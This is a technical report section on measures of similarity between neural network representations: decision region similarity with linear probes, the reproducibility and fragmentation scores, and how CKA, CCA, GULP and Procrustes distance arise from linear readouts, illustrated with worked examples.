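Unlike CKA, decision region similarity needs labels and a task. It developed from a comparison of whole networks, which need no probe because their last layer gives a score for each class.

### The reproducibility score for whole networks

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) trained the same architectures several times from different random weights and compared the decision regions of the trained networks. Earlier work had compared predictions only at test images. Somepalli and colleagues also wanted to know how networks divide the space between images, so they compared predictions on planes that each pass through three randomly chosen training images.

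Every point on such a plane is itself an image. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are three photographs written as lists of pixel values, the points on the plane through them have the form

$$x = x_1 + a(x_2 - x_1) + b(x_3 - x_1) = (1-a-b)\,x_1 + a\,x_2 + b\,x_3,$$

which is a pixel-by-pixel blend. At $a = b = 1/3$ all three photographs show through equally. A plane has no edges, so Somepalli and colleagues cut out a rectangle, the truncated plane, with one side parallel to the line from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and the other at right angles to it. The rectangle reaches slightly past the photographs. They chose planes through real images because networks give nearly uniform labels on planes through random noise.

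Their reproducibility score for two networks with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ is

$$R(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{|f(S_T,\theta_1)\cap f(S_T,\theta_2)|}{|S_T|}\right].$$

Here $T$ is a random triplet of images, $S_T$ is the set of sampled points on its truncated plane, and $f(S_T,\theta)$ is the set of pairs of a point and its predicted label. A pair belongs to both sets exactly when both networks give that point the same label, so the fraction is the share of points they label the same. Somepalli and colleagues estimated the average from 500 triplets with 2,500 points each, 1.25 million points in total. With 5 training runs per architecture, each comparison took 6.25 million predictions.

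They call the score "intersection over union", but the formula divides by the number of points, not by the size of the union. If two networks agree on a share $R$ of the points, the union contains $(2-R)\,|S_T|$ pairs, so the true intersection over union is $R/(2-R)$. An agreement of 83.74 per cent would become 72 per cent on that scale.

The table gives their results for four architectures on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 and VGG are convolutional networks. The Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer split the image into patches and combine information across them, ViT with attention and MLP-Mixer with fully connected layers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, and Adam also adapts the step size for each weight. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) steers training towards weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. Each cell shows the reproducibility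 score, then the mean test accuracy, both in per cent.

| Architecture | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.81 / 93.04 | 83.74 / 95.30 | 87.22 / 95.68 |
| VGG | 81.19 / 92.87 | 80.92 / 93.13 | 84.21 / 93.90 |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80 / 82.22 | 66.51 / 82.04 | 68.06 / 82.18 |
| ViT | 69.55 / 70.89 | 75.13 / 75.49 | 75.19 / 74.72 |

Somepalli and colleagues conclude that SGD produces more reproducible decision regions than Adam and that SAM raises reproducibility further. SGD clearly improved the scores of ResNet-18 and ViT, but VGG and MLP-Mixer scored slightly higher with Adam. SAM had the highest score for every architecture, though its lead over plain SGD for ViT was only 0.06 points, a negligible difference.

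Another of their experiments gives some reason to trust the score. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a trained teacher, so its decision regions should resemble the teacher's. In almost every combination of student and teacher, the distilled student scored higher with the teacher than did a network with the same architecture and starting weights trained in the usual way.

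They also varied the width of ResNet-18, with and without false labels on 20 per cent of the training images. Different runs agreed well when the networks were very narrow or very wide. Agreement fell near the width at which the network can only just fit its training data, and it fell much further with the false labels.

### From networks to layers

Yehuda Dar, who had worked on the reproducibility score, and Yuval Sharon applied its comparison to single layers during training, using linear probes to supply the class labels. They described the method in *How Does Perfect Fitting Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024), which they revised and retitled in 2025. The method compares one layer $L$ of a network trained on CIFAR-10 at two epochs $t$ and $t'$ as follows.

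1. Load the network as it was at epoch $t$, freeze its weights, and keep the part from the input up to layer $L$. Call this part $f_L^{(t)}$.
2. Compute the layer's representations of all 50,000 training images and train a linear probe on them to predict the ten classes. Sharon and Dar used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 for 10 epochs, and the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class.
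3. Do the same at epoch $t'$ with a new probe, which shares no weights with the one from epoch $t$.
4. Choose 500 random triplets of training images and lay a uniform grid of 2,500 points on the truncated plane of each. These triplets stay the same for all comparisons.
5. Feed each of the 1.25 million points through $f_L^{(t)}$ and its probe, then through $f_L^{(t')}$ and its probe, and record both labels.
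6. Divide the number of points with equal labels by 1.25 million.

Written as a formula, with $\hat y_t(x)$ for the label that the probe from epoch $t$ gives to input $x$, $N$ for the number of planes and $G$ for the number of grid points on each,

$$\mathrm{DRS}\left(f_L^{(t)}, f_L^{(t')}\right) = \frac{1}{NG}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{Q}_j}\mathbb{I}\left[\hat y_t(x) = \hat y_{t'}(x)\right].$$

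$\mathcal{Q}_j$ is the grid on plane $j$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the labels are equal and 0 otherwise. DRS is symmetric in the two epochs and lies between 0 and 1. The formula also works for layers from different networks, provided their probes predict the same classes.

A single plane with a 3 by 3 grid is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the plane passes through photographs of a cat, a dog and a frog, which lie at the top left, top right and bottom left of the grid. The probes from the two epochs give these labels, with C for cat, D for dog and F for frog:

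$$t:\;\begin{pmatrix} C & C & D\\ C & D & D\\ F & F & D\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad t':\;\begin{pmatrix} C & C & D\\ C & C & D\\ F & F & F\end{pmatrix}$$

The two probes' labels differ at the centre and bottom-right points and match at the other seven, so DRS is $7/9 \approx 0.78$. If the probes agreed everywhere on a second plane of nine points, the DRS over both planes would be $16/18 \approx 0.89$.

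Sharon and Dar's probe has the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$, without the offset $b$ that linear probes usually have. Class $i$ scores higher than class $j$ exactly where $(w_i - w_j)\cdot h > 0$. Multiplying the activation vector $h$ by a positive number doesn't change this sign, so the label depends only on the direction of $h$, not its length. Every border between two classes passes through $h = 0$.

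### Why not compare accuracies or weights

In the 3 by 3 example, both probes label all three photographs correctly but disagree on two of the nine points. This matters for the training runs that Sharon and Dar studied, which continued long after the network had fitted its training data perfectly. Once a probe also labels every training image correctly, its training accuracy can't rise, but its decision regions can still change.

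Test accuracy does not determine agreement either. The ViT runs with SGD averaged about 75.5 per cent test accuracy, and the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* reports 86.94 per cent agreement between ViT runs. MLP-Mixer runs were more accurate, at about 82 per cent, but agreed less, at 82.55 per cent.

Comparing the probes' weights is unreliable because different weights can give the same classifier, although it would avoid having to choose inputs. Adding the same vector $v$ to every row of $W$ adds $v\cdot h$ to every class score, which changes neither the label nor the softmax values, so infinitely many weight matrices describe the same classifier. The weights also have meaning only together with the representation. In the earlier two-neuron example, rotating the activations turned the weights $(1,-1)$ into the perpendicular $(1,1)$ without changing any score.

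The same fact explains why we need a new probe at each epoch. If we trained a probe at epoch $t$ and applied it unchanged at $t'$, we would mistake a mere rotation of the layer for a loss of information. Braun and colleagues simulated a similar situation by letting the weights of two-layer linear networks drift at random among settings that solve the task equally well. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden layer rapidly became inaccurate, even though the output weights adapted to the new hidden activations and the networks' outputs on the training data stayed the same.

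DRS also discards how strongly a probe favours its label. A point labelled cat at both epochs counts as full agreement, even if cat scores far above dog at one epoch and barely above it at the other. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) instead correlates decoded decisions image by image, for brains as well as networks.

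### Do similar representations give similar regions?

Sharon and Dar base DRS on the idea that similar representations lead to similar decision regions of their probes. This seems plausible, and for a fixed probe there is a simple argument for it. Suppose that the representation of an input moves from $h$ to $h'$. The lead of class $i$ over class $j$ then changes by

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot(h' - h),$$

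which is at most $\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert\,\lVert h' - h\rVert$ in size. If the move is small, the label can change only where the lead was already small, that is, near a border.

This argument is incomplete for DRS because each epoch has its own probe. It also requires that probes trained on two similar representations end up as similar classifiers, which depends on the details of probe training.

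The premise also depends on what "similar" means. If it means a high CKA, there are clear counterexamples. Take a layer with one large component of variance 100 that has nothing to do with the classes and one small component of variance 1 that separates cats from dogs perfectly. In another layer the large component is the same, but the small one is unrelated both to the classes and to the first layer's small component. The CKA between the two layers is

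$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.9999.$$

A probe on the layer with the useful small component can label every image correctly. The other layer holds no information about the classes, so its probe will label about half of the images correctly if cats and dogs are equally common. Two layers can therefore have nearly identical Gram matrices but very different decision regions.

Similar decision regions do not always imply similar representations. In the earlier example of the stretched layer, probes could agree perfectly at a CKA of 0.49. Sharon and Dar do not claim this converse, but a reader who takes a high DRS as evidence that a layer has stopped changing is assuming that similar regions imply similar representations.

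A more general reason is that a probe uses only information that helps predict its target. Suppose one layer encodes both the animal in a photograph and the colour of the background, and another encodes only the animal. If the background does not help identify the animal, probes trained to tell cats from dogs may have identical decision regions on the two layers. If the target were the background colour, only the probe on the first layer could predict it. DRS would be 1 for the animal classes and might be close to chance for the colours, with no change in either layer.

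Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. Some of their networks passed on only the input directions that the task required, while others also passed on irrelevant ones. The regression did worst when it predicted a network with the irrelevant directions from one without them, even when both networks computed the same function. The irrelevant directions did not affect the output, so comparing outputs would not have revealed this difference.

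Braun and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network, with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then reshaped the hidden activations of 1,024 training images until they formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the network's predicted label the same for every image in the training set. The output layer is a linear classifier on the hidden layer, much like a probe, so a linear readout can give the same labels from two very different arrangements of the activations.

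This doesn't quite show that DRS would be high, because the constraint applied only to training images and DRS compares labels mostly at points between them. But Braun and colleagues also changed the hidden geometry with transformations that preserve the network's output for every input, including all points on the planes. If the network's own output layer served as the probe, DRS would be exactly 1. The actual procedure trains a new probe, which might find a different solution, so the result is less certain.

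Braun and colleagues prove that in two-layer linear networks, how often the converse fails in practice depends on which solutions training favours. Among networks that fit the training data equally well, those least disturbed by random noise in their weights all have the same table of similarities between hidden representations. If training tends to find such networks, then networks that compute the same function also have the same geometry. Braun and colleagues suggest that regularisation favouring small weights could have this effect, but they call it an inductive bias and not a general principle. Their proof covers linear networks, and for ReLU networks they have only supporting simulations.

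Needing a target also limits where DRS can be used. For a classifier, the network's own classes are an obvious choice. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) considers the more common case where nobody knows what function a layer computes, and argues that without a target it is unclear how a probe should transform the layers for comparison. The paper compares the distances between inputs in each layer directly, using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance from optimal transport.

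A linear probe can miss a close relationship between a layer and a known target. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the target is $\sin(x)$ and the layer computes its square, $\sin^2(x)$. No linear function of the layer's value recovers the target, because $\sin(x)$ and $-\sin(x)$ have the same square.

### Drawing the regions and counting fragments

When a CKA score falls, there is no obvious way to picture what has changed, because the score summarises a table of inner products. DRS compares labels on a plane, which can be drawn as a map with one colour per class. If DRS between two epochs is 0.78, a reader can see from the maps whether one border has shifted a little or small patches have appeared all over the plane. The labels also show which class replaced which, as in the 3 by 3 example, where one dog point became cat and another became frog.

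Somepalli and colleagues used such maps to study mislabelled images. They mapped planes in input space through three photographs of cars, one of them mislabelled in the training data. When ResNet-18 was just wide enough to fit its training data, the regions were chaotic, and the mislabelled photograph lay barely inside a region of its false class. In a network of standard width, the photograph lay in the middle of a much smoother region. They also measured the distance from images to the nearest border in random directions, which grew with network width even for mislabelled images. Wide networks made fewer test errors despite having larger regions around mislabelled images, a pattern that a single agreement score could not have shown.

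Somepalli and colleagues also turned the visual impression of chaos into a number, the fragmentation score. A fragment is a connected patch of points with the same label, and the score is the average number of fragments per plane,

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[F(\theta, T)\right],$$

where $F(\theta,T)$ is the count on the truncated plane of triplet $T$. They found the patches with a watershed algorithm, a standard image-processing method for dividing a picture into regions, and averaged the counts over 1,000 triplets. For ResNet-18 with false labels, the score had a sharp peak near the width at which agreement between runs broke down.

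Fragmentation and DRS measure different things. Both grids in the 3 by 3 example have three fragments, one per class, although their labels differ at two points. If the bottom-right point at epoch $t'$ were cat instead of frog, and only points that lie side by side counted as connected, that point would be a separate fragment and the total would rise to four. DRS would still be 7/9, because the probe from epoch $t$ labels that point dog. Fragmentation also needs only one classifier, so it can be plotted over training, whereas DRS compares a pair of epochs.

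Sharon and Dar counted the fragments during training, both for linear probes at each layer and for the network's final output, to measure how complex each layer's task-related features are. If the layers below the probe were linear, each class would occupy at most one convex patch of the plane, so ten classes would produce at most ten fragments.

### The cost of DRS

This extra detail requires more computation. In the 2024 version, Sharon and Dar report that DRS took about 3 days on 12 GPUs for each model, while CKA took about 15 hours on 6 GPUs. DRS therefore used about 864 GPU-hours per model, nearly ten times the 90 that CKA used.

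Most of the computation comes from the number of epochs. For ResNet-18, Sharon and Dar computed DRS at every epoch up to 300, every third epoch up to 900 and every fifth after that, or about 1,100 of the 4,000 epochs. Each of these epochs requires training a new probe for every layer on 50,000 images and then labeling 1.25 million plane points, so the network processes about 1.4 billion plane points over the whole run. Comparing the epochs takes little computation, because the labels can be stored and each of the more than 600,000 pairs of epochs requires only a count of equal entries.

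The computation required for DRS limited how many DRS results there are. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Sharon and Dar computed CKA at all 4,000 epochs. In the 2024 version, they computed DRS for only three training settings, compared with 16 for CKA. The 2025 revision has DRS results for seven of its 22 settings, including some with SGD and some on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Only CKA results are available for the narrower versions of ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50.

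## How kernel and probe comparisons are related mathematically

Linear CKA, like DRS, can be derived from linear readouts, although the two measurements look very different. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show this for CKA in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Their derivation takes only a few lines of algebra and makes clear where CKA and DRS differ.

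### The best readout of one target

Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers for the same $M$ inputs, with every column centered. A target $z$ is a list of $M$ numbers, one per input, such as +1 for each cat and −1 for each dog. A linear readout gives the neurons weights $w$ and outputs $Xw$. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

$$\frac{1}{M}z^\top Xw - \frac{1}{2}w^\top G(X)\,w.$$

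The first term is large when the readout lines up with the target. The second is a penalty, without which the first could grow forever. The matrix $G(X)$ determines what the penalty charges for. Harvey and colleagues mostly use

$$G(X) = a\,C_X + b\,I, \qquad C_X = \tfrac{1}{M}X^\top X,$$

where $a$ sets the price of large outputs and $b$ the price of large weights. They have brains in mind as well as artificial networks, and compare the first price to the energy a neuron spends on firing and the second to the cost of maintaining strong synapses.

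Setting the gradient to zero gives the best weights, $w^* = \frac{1}{M}G(X)^{-1}X^\top z$. With $a = 1$ and $b = \lambda$, these are the weights of ridge regression, which is least squares with an added penalty of $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. The readout on the $M$ inputs is then

$$Xw^* = K_X z, \qquad K_X = \tfrac{1}{M}X\,G(X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

The matrix $K_X$ turns any target into the layer's best readout of it. The second layer has its own matrix $K_Y$ and weights $v^*$. Harvey and colleagues define the decoding similarity of the two layers for the target $z$ as the inner product of the two readouts,

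$$\langle Xw^*, Yv^*\rangle = z^\top K_X K_Y z.$$

The decoding similarity is large when the target $z$ can be read out linearly from both layers and the two readouts rise and fall on the same inputs. If one layer has no linear information about $z$, its readout is zero everywhere, so the decoding similarity is also zero.

### Averaging over targets gives CKA

A score that doesn't depend on one target can be had by averaging over many. Suppose we flip a coin for each image and set its target value to +1 or −1. Then $z_i^2$ is always 1, and $z_iz_j$ averages to 0 for two different images, so $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] = I$. Therefore

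$$\mathbb{E}\left[z^\top K_XK_Y z\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y\,zz^\top)\right] = \mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y).$$

The average depends only on the covariance of the targets, so independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 would give the same value as coin flips.

Now let the penalty charge only for large weights, $G(X) = bI$. Then $K_X = XX^\top/(Mb)$, which is the centered Gram matrix times a constant. Dividing by each layer's average decoding similarity with itself removes the constant and leaves

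$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F\,\lVert K_Y\rVert_F} = \mathrm{CKA}(X,Y).$$

We could obtain linear CKA by fitting penalised readouts on both layers to the same coin flips, taking the inner product of their outputs, averaging over all possible sequences of flips and normalising. The average has a closed form, so no fitting is needed. But the equivalence means that CKA already compares readouts, so the contrast between "geometry" and "probes" is less sharp than it seems.

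*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) accordingly lists CKA among its decoding metrics, and shows that such metrics can miss differences in how neurons are organised. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the neurons of some networks formed sharply tuned clusters, while those of the baseline networks responded to several digits in a graded way. CKA was 0.976 for both kinds of network, but the paper's own measure of how the neurons are organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502.

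The readouts behind CKA are unusual, though. With $G(X) = bI$, the best weights are $X^\top z/(Mb)$, so each neuron's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target. Unlike ordinary regression weights, these don't correct for neurons that duplicate each other, which is why copies of a neuron can distort CKA so badly. Ridge regression gives the same weights, up to scale, when $\lambda$ is much larger than any variance in the layer, so CKA corresponds to probes under an extremely strong penalty.

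### Other penalties give other measures

The same derivation with other values of $a$ and $b$ yields several known measures, which differ in how $K_X$ scales each principal component. If a target follows a component's pattern over the inputs, and that component has variance $s$, then $K_X$ multiplies the target by $s/(as+b)$.

| Measure | $a$ | $b$ | Factor for a component of variance $s$ | What it compares |
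|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 | any positive number | $s/b$ | Normalised inner product of readouts |
| CCA (mean squared) | 1 | 0 | 1 | Normalised inner product of readouts |
| GULP | 1 | $\lambda$ | $s/(s+\lambda)$ | Distance between readouts |

CCA results from least squares with no penalty on large weights, so a component with tiny variance counts as much as the largest one. The formula in the table gives the average squared canonical correlation when both layers have the same width and no redundant neurons. GULP lies between CCA and CKA. With a small $\lambda$ it behaves like CCA, and with a large $\lambda$ the factor becomes nearly proportional to $s$, as in CKA.

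Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, had arrived at this measure earlier, directly from the idea that two representations are similar if they are equally useful for linear prediction. They first center each representation and scale it to a total variance of 1. For two representations $\phi$ and $\psi$ and a given target, let $\beta_\lambda$ and $\gamma_\lambda$ be the ridge regression weights. The GULP distance is the largest root-mean-square gap between the two predictions,

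$$d_\lambda(\phi,\psi) = \sup_{\eta}\left(\mathbb{E}\left(\beta_\lambda^\top\phi(x) - \gamma_\lambda^\top\psi(x)\right)^2\right)^{1/2},$$

over all targets $\eta$ whose mean square is at most 1. For $\lambda > 0$ the distance is zero only if one representation is a rotation or reflection of the other.

This definition describes a worst case, but the formula that Boix-Adserà and colleagues compute does not. On a sample of inputs, their formula amounts to $\lVert K_X - K_Y\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $K_X - K_Y$. The worst single target would give only the largest of those squares. The discrepancy arises in their proof, which moves the maximum over targets inside an average over inputs, a step that in general yields an upper bound. A small GULP distance therefore still guarantees that no target of bounded size leads to very different predictions. As an exact quantity,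 however, the formula is the average that Harvey and colleagues derive,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Xw^* - Yv^*\rVert^2 = \lVert K_X - K_Y\rVert_F^2,$$

with the expectation again over random targets.

The choice of penalty $\lambda$ can change conclusions about training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained 16 copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs and tracked the average distance between the copies. With a large $\lambda$, the GULP distance fell smoothly. With a small $\lambda$, differences between the networks stood out around epoch 25. CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance changed very little or rose for a while. A small $\lambda$ also loosens the bound on the estimation error, which grows as $1/\lambda^3$.

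The weight that CKA puts on large components seems to help it tell kinds of network apart. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that linear CKA and other measures that preserve geometry separated model families more reliably than CCA-based measures or linear prediction of one representation from another. A measure that separates model families well could still be poor at showing whether a particular feature is readable.

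### Procrustes distance as a stricter test

Harvey and colleagues also connect readouts to Procrustes distance, the distance left after the best rotation. First rescale the activations to $\tilde X = XG(X)^{-1/2}/\sqrt{M}$, so that $\tilde X\tilde X^\top = K_X$, do the same for $Y$, and choose the penalty so that $K_X$ and $K_Y$ both have trace 1. Write $P$ for the Procrustes distance between $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, and $D^2$ for the average squared distance between readouts. Then

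$$\frac{P^4}{R} \;\le\; D^2 \;\le\; \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R}.$$

$R$ is the participation ratio of $K_X - K_Y$, which estimates how many directions the difference between the layers is spread over. When $K_X$ and $K_Y$ both have trace 1, $R$ is at least 2.

By the right-hand inequality, if the Procrustes distance is small, the readouts must be close on average. The reverse holds only if $R$ is small. For example, if $D^2 = 0.01$, the squared Procrustes distance is at most 0.14 (out of a possible 2) when $R = 2$, but between 0.27 and 1 when $R = 100$. Many small differences can add up to a large Procrustes distance even when the average squared gap between readouts is low.

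### An example with four inputs

Being close on average doesn't mean being close on the target one cares about. The following example is this report's own. It reduces the earlier case, of two layers that share only a large and irrelevant component, to four inputs and adds the opposite case. It uses three patterns over the inputs:

$$n = (1,1,-1,-1), \qquad z = (1,-1,1,-1), \qquad u = (1,-1,-1,1).$$

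Let $z$ be the class (cat or dog, say) and $n$ something irrelevant, such as a bright or dark background. Each entry of $u$ is the product of the matching entries of $n$ and $z$. The patterns $z$, $n$ and $u$ each sum to zero, and the inner product of any two is zero.

Take two layers with two neurons each, $X = (10n, z)$ and $Y = (10n, u)$. In both, the first neuron responds strongly to the background. The columns are already centered, so the Gram matrices are

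$$XX^\top = 100\,nn^\top + zz^\top, \qquad YY^\top = 100\,nn^\top + uu^\top.$$

The squared entries of $nn^\top$ add up to $(n\cdot n)^2 = 16$, and the same is true of the other two patterns. The products of matching entries of $nn^\top$ and $zz^\top$ add up to $(n\cdot z)^2 = 0$, and likewise for the other pairs. This gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{16\times 100^2}{16\times(100^2+1)} = \frac{10000}{10001} \approx 0.9999.$$

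A linear readout of $X$ with weights $(0,1)$ classifies all four inputs correctly. No linear readout of $Y$ can do so, even with an offset. Any such readout is a combination of $n$, $u$ and a constant, so its inner product with $z$ is zero, whereas a readout with the correct sign on all four inputs would have a positive inner product with $z$. Training a probe on $Y$ by least squares gives zero weights. Training with cross-entropy does too, because that loss is convex and its gradient is zero at zero weights. The trained probe therefore outputs zero, the boundary between cat and dog, on every input.

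Now keep $X$ but let the second layer be $Y = (10u, z)$. Its Gram matrix is $100\,uu^\top + zz^\top$, which shares only the small term with that of $X$:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{16\times 1}{16\times(100^2+1)} = \frac{1}{10001} \approx 0.0001.$$

A linear probe with weights $(0,1)$ recovers the class from either layer. Least squares puts all the weight on the second neuron in both layers because neither $n$ nor $u$ is correlated with $z$. A cross-entropy probe trained from zero weights does the same. The probes on the two layers therefore make the same prediction for every input.

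The theorem explains both results. With the penalty $G = I$, the matrix $K_X$ multiplies each of the three patterns by a number:

| Target | Factor for $(10n, z)$ | Factor for $(10n, u)$ | Factor for $(10u, z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $z$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $u$ | 0 | 1 | 100 |

CKA is the cosine between two of these columns. (A constant target would add a row of zeros.) Agreement or disagreement about $z$ enters the average, but the readouts of $n$ and $u$ can be a hundred times larger. Because the inner product multiplies two readouts, a shared component that is a hundred times larger in both columns contributes 10,000 times as much.

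Other measures react differently to the same pairs. For Procrustes and GULP, each layer is first scaled to a total variance of 1.

| Measure | $(10n, z)$ and $(10n, u)$ | $(10n, z)$ and $(10u, z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| CCA (mean squared) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Squared GULP distance, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| Can a probe read $z$ from both layers? | No | Yes |

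None of the four measures rates the second pair as more similar than the first. CCA rates the two pairs as equally similar, because it counts one shared direction out of two in each. For the first pair, the GULP formula gives 0.50, while the definition, which uses the worst single target, gives 0.25.

The small Procrustes distance for the first pair is consistent with the bound, which limits the size of the gap between readouts. After scaling, the readout of $z$ is $z/101$ from $X$ and zero from $Y$. The gap is tiny, but the readout from $X$ has the right sign on every input, while the readout from $Y$ has no sign. A classifier that uses only signs treats $z/101$ exactly like $z$.

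The example is deliberately extreme. CKA and a probe for the classes could disagree much less in a layer whose largest components separate the classes. It is plausible that the largest components do this in the last hidden layer of a trained classifier, where networks share about as many components as there are classes. It is less plausible in early layers, where brightness and colour may account for much of the variance.

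### Are random targets a fair test?

One objection to the averaging argument is that people don't train probes on random labels. Random targets are as likely to give two nearly identical photographs of the same cat opposite values as equal ones, whereas real tasks nearly always give them the same label. An average dominated by random targets may therefore be a poor guide to any task that matters.

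Harvey and colleagues' framework has room for a reply, because the identity covariance is optional. For any distribution of targets with $K_z = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$, the average decoding similarity is

$$\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_zK_Y).$$

An entry of $K_z$ measures how strongly the target values of two inputs are related. Making it large for images that look alike favours targets that vary smoothly from image to image. Alternatively, $K_z$ can be built from actual tasks. For CIFAR-10, each of the ten classes can have a target $z$ that is 1 on its own images and 0 elsewhere. The sum of the ten matrices $zz^\top$ then has a 1 wherever two images belong to the same class and a 0 everywhere else. This sum has rank 10, while the identity matrix on the training set has rank 50,000, so the class targets span only 10 of the 50,000 dimensions that CKA averages over.

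Weighting helps only if the weights are strong enough. In the first pair of the example, suppose $K_z$ gives $z$ and $u$ each $k$ times the weight of $n$. The normalised score becomes $10000/(10000+k)$, so lowering it to 0.5 requires $k = 10{,}000$. A moderate preference for realistic targets would barely change the score.

*Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2025) provides some evidence of how much this matters for real networks. Harvey and colleagues measured how similarly 56 trained and untrained image networks predicted a set of natural targets, the responses of small volumes of tissue in V4, a visual area of the human brain, to 1,000 photographs. Among the trained networks, the resulting clusters resembled those from CKA. They suggest that CKA may be a reasonable aggregate when the target covariance is close to the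 identity or when there is no obvious target to choose. The evidence is a visual comparison of two maps, and brain responses are a large and varied set of targets, so we can't infer from it how well CKA would stand in for a single ten-way classification.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested single targets more directly. They took 37 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, gave 5,000 images random labels and fitted ridge regressions to predict the labels from each network's last hidden layer. For each pair of networks, they measured how far the predictions differed on 3,000 other images. At every penalty they tried, GULP with the same $\lambda$ ranked the pairs most accurately. They then replaced the random labels with a real target, the age of a person in a face photograph. GULP with a matching $\lambda$ was far better than the older measures at the strongest and weakest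 penalties. At the two intermediate penalties, GULP with $\lambda = 0.01$ did about as well as CKA and Procrustes distance. An average over random targets can therefore be informative about a real target, at least for regression with a similar penalty.

Instead of averaging, one can look for the targets on which two layers agree most or least. Among targets of length 1, the highest and lowest decoding similarities are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

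$$\tfrac{1}{2}(K_XK_Y + K_YK_X),$$

and the matching eigenvectors are the targets themselves. In the first pair of the example, the best target is the background $n$, and the worst value, zero, is reached by both $z$ and $u$.

The worst-case decoding similarity, meaning the minimum over targets, is never above zero, even for a layer compared with itself. This is because centered activations cannot express a constant target, so its similarity is always zero. The minimum can also be negative. For example, if each layer has a single direction and the two directions have a cosine of 0.5, some target produces readouts that point in opposing directions overall. The largest squared eigenvalue of $K_X - K_Y$, the worst case that GULP was meant to capture, is easier to interpret because it is zero for identical layers.

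The worst target may be more useful than its score because it shows what the layers represent differently. Harvey and colleagues (2025) computed it for V4 in one person and the second-to-last layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. When they sorted the photographs by target value, the order was "somewhat interpretable" in terms of colour or subject.

### Four differences between CKA and DRS

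Sharon and Dar describe one of their two measures as task-specific and the other as making no explicit use of the task. The measures do differ in their choice of target, but DRS also uses hard labels, a classification loss and inputs from outside the data set. The theorem addresses these four differences to very different degrees.

The relation between CKA and probes fully accounts for the choice of target. Replacing the average over targets with the ten class targets turns CKA into a comparison of class readouts, which still has a closed form.

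The mathematical relation between kernel and probe comparisons does not cover hard labels. Decoding similarity compares the values of the readouts, while DRS uses only the winning class. Suppose one two-class probe outputs $(10, 0.1, -0.1, -10)$ on four inputs and another outputs $(10, -0.1, 0.1, -10)$. Their cosine is 0.9998, but they give the same label to only two of the four inputs. Probes that output $(10, 1, -1, -10)$ and $(1, 10, -10, -1)$ have a cosine of only 0.20 but agree on every label. Confident outputs dominate decoding similarity, whereas inputs near a decision boundary can dominate DRS.

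The theorem also does not cover classification loss. The derivation works because the best readout $K_Xz$ is linear in the target, so the average over targets depends only on their covariance. With cross-entropy loss, how much an image influences the weights depends on how well the probe already classifies it, and no fixed matrix maps targets to readouts. Harvey and colleagues leave linear classifiers to future work. There is some evidence that this difference matters in practice. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues repeated their random-label test with two classes and logistic regression, GULP lost its advantage over the other distances.

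The theorem covers new inputs in part. Harvey and colleagues show that as the number of sampled inputs grows, the average decoding similarity settles on a value for the whole distribution they came from. The points on a plane through three photographs are pixel blends, which come from a different distribution. It is easy to extend the algebra to them. Let $\hat X$ and $\hat Y$ be the activations of the two layers at the plane points, and fit the readouts on the photographs as before with $G = bI$. Up to a constant, the average inner product of the readouts at the plane points is

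$$\mathrm{tr}\left(Y^\top X\,\hat X^\top\hat Y\right).$$

For every pair of neurons, this multiplies their covariance on the photographs by their covariance on the blends. If the two sets of covariances match, the result is close to the numerator of CKA. They may not match, and whether they do cannot be determined from CKA on the photographs alone.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet formed similar clusters under GULP when the inputs were handwritten digits or faces. But they used these images both to fit the readouts and to compare them, whereas DRS fits its probes on photographs and compares them on blends.

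If CKA and DRS disagree about a training run, any of the four differences could be responsible. A quick check would be to compute $\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_zK_Y)$ with the class targets on the original photographs and normalise it in the same way as CKA. This keeps CKA's penalty and changes only the target. If the new score follows DRS, the choice of target probably explains the disagreement. If it stays close to CKA, the labels, the training of the probe or the blended images are more likely to be responsible.

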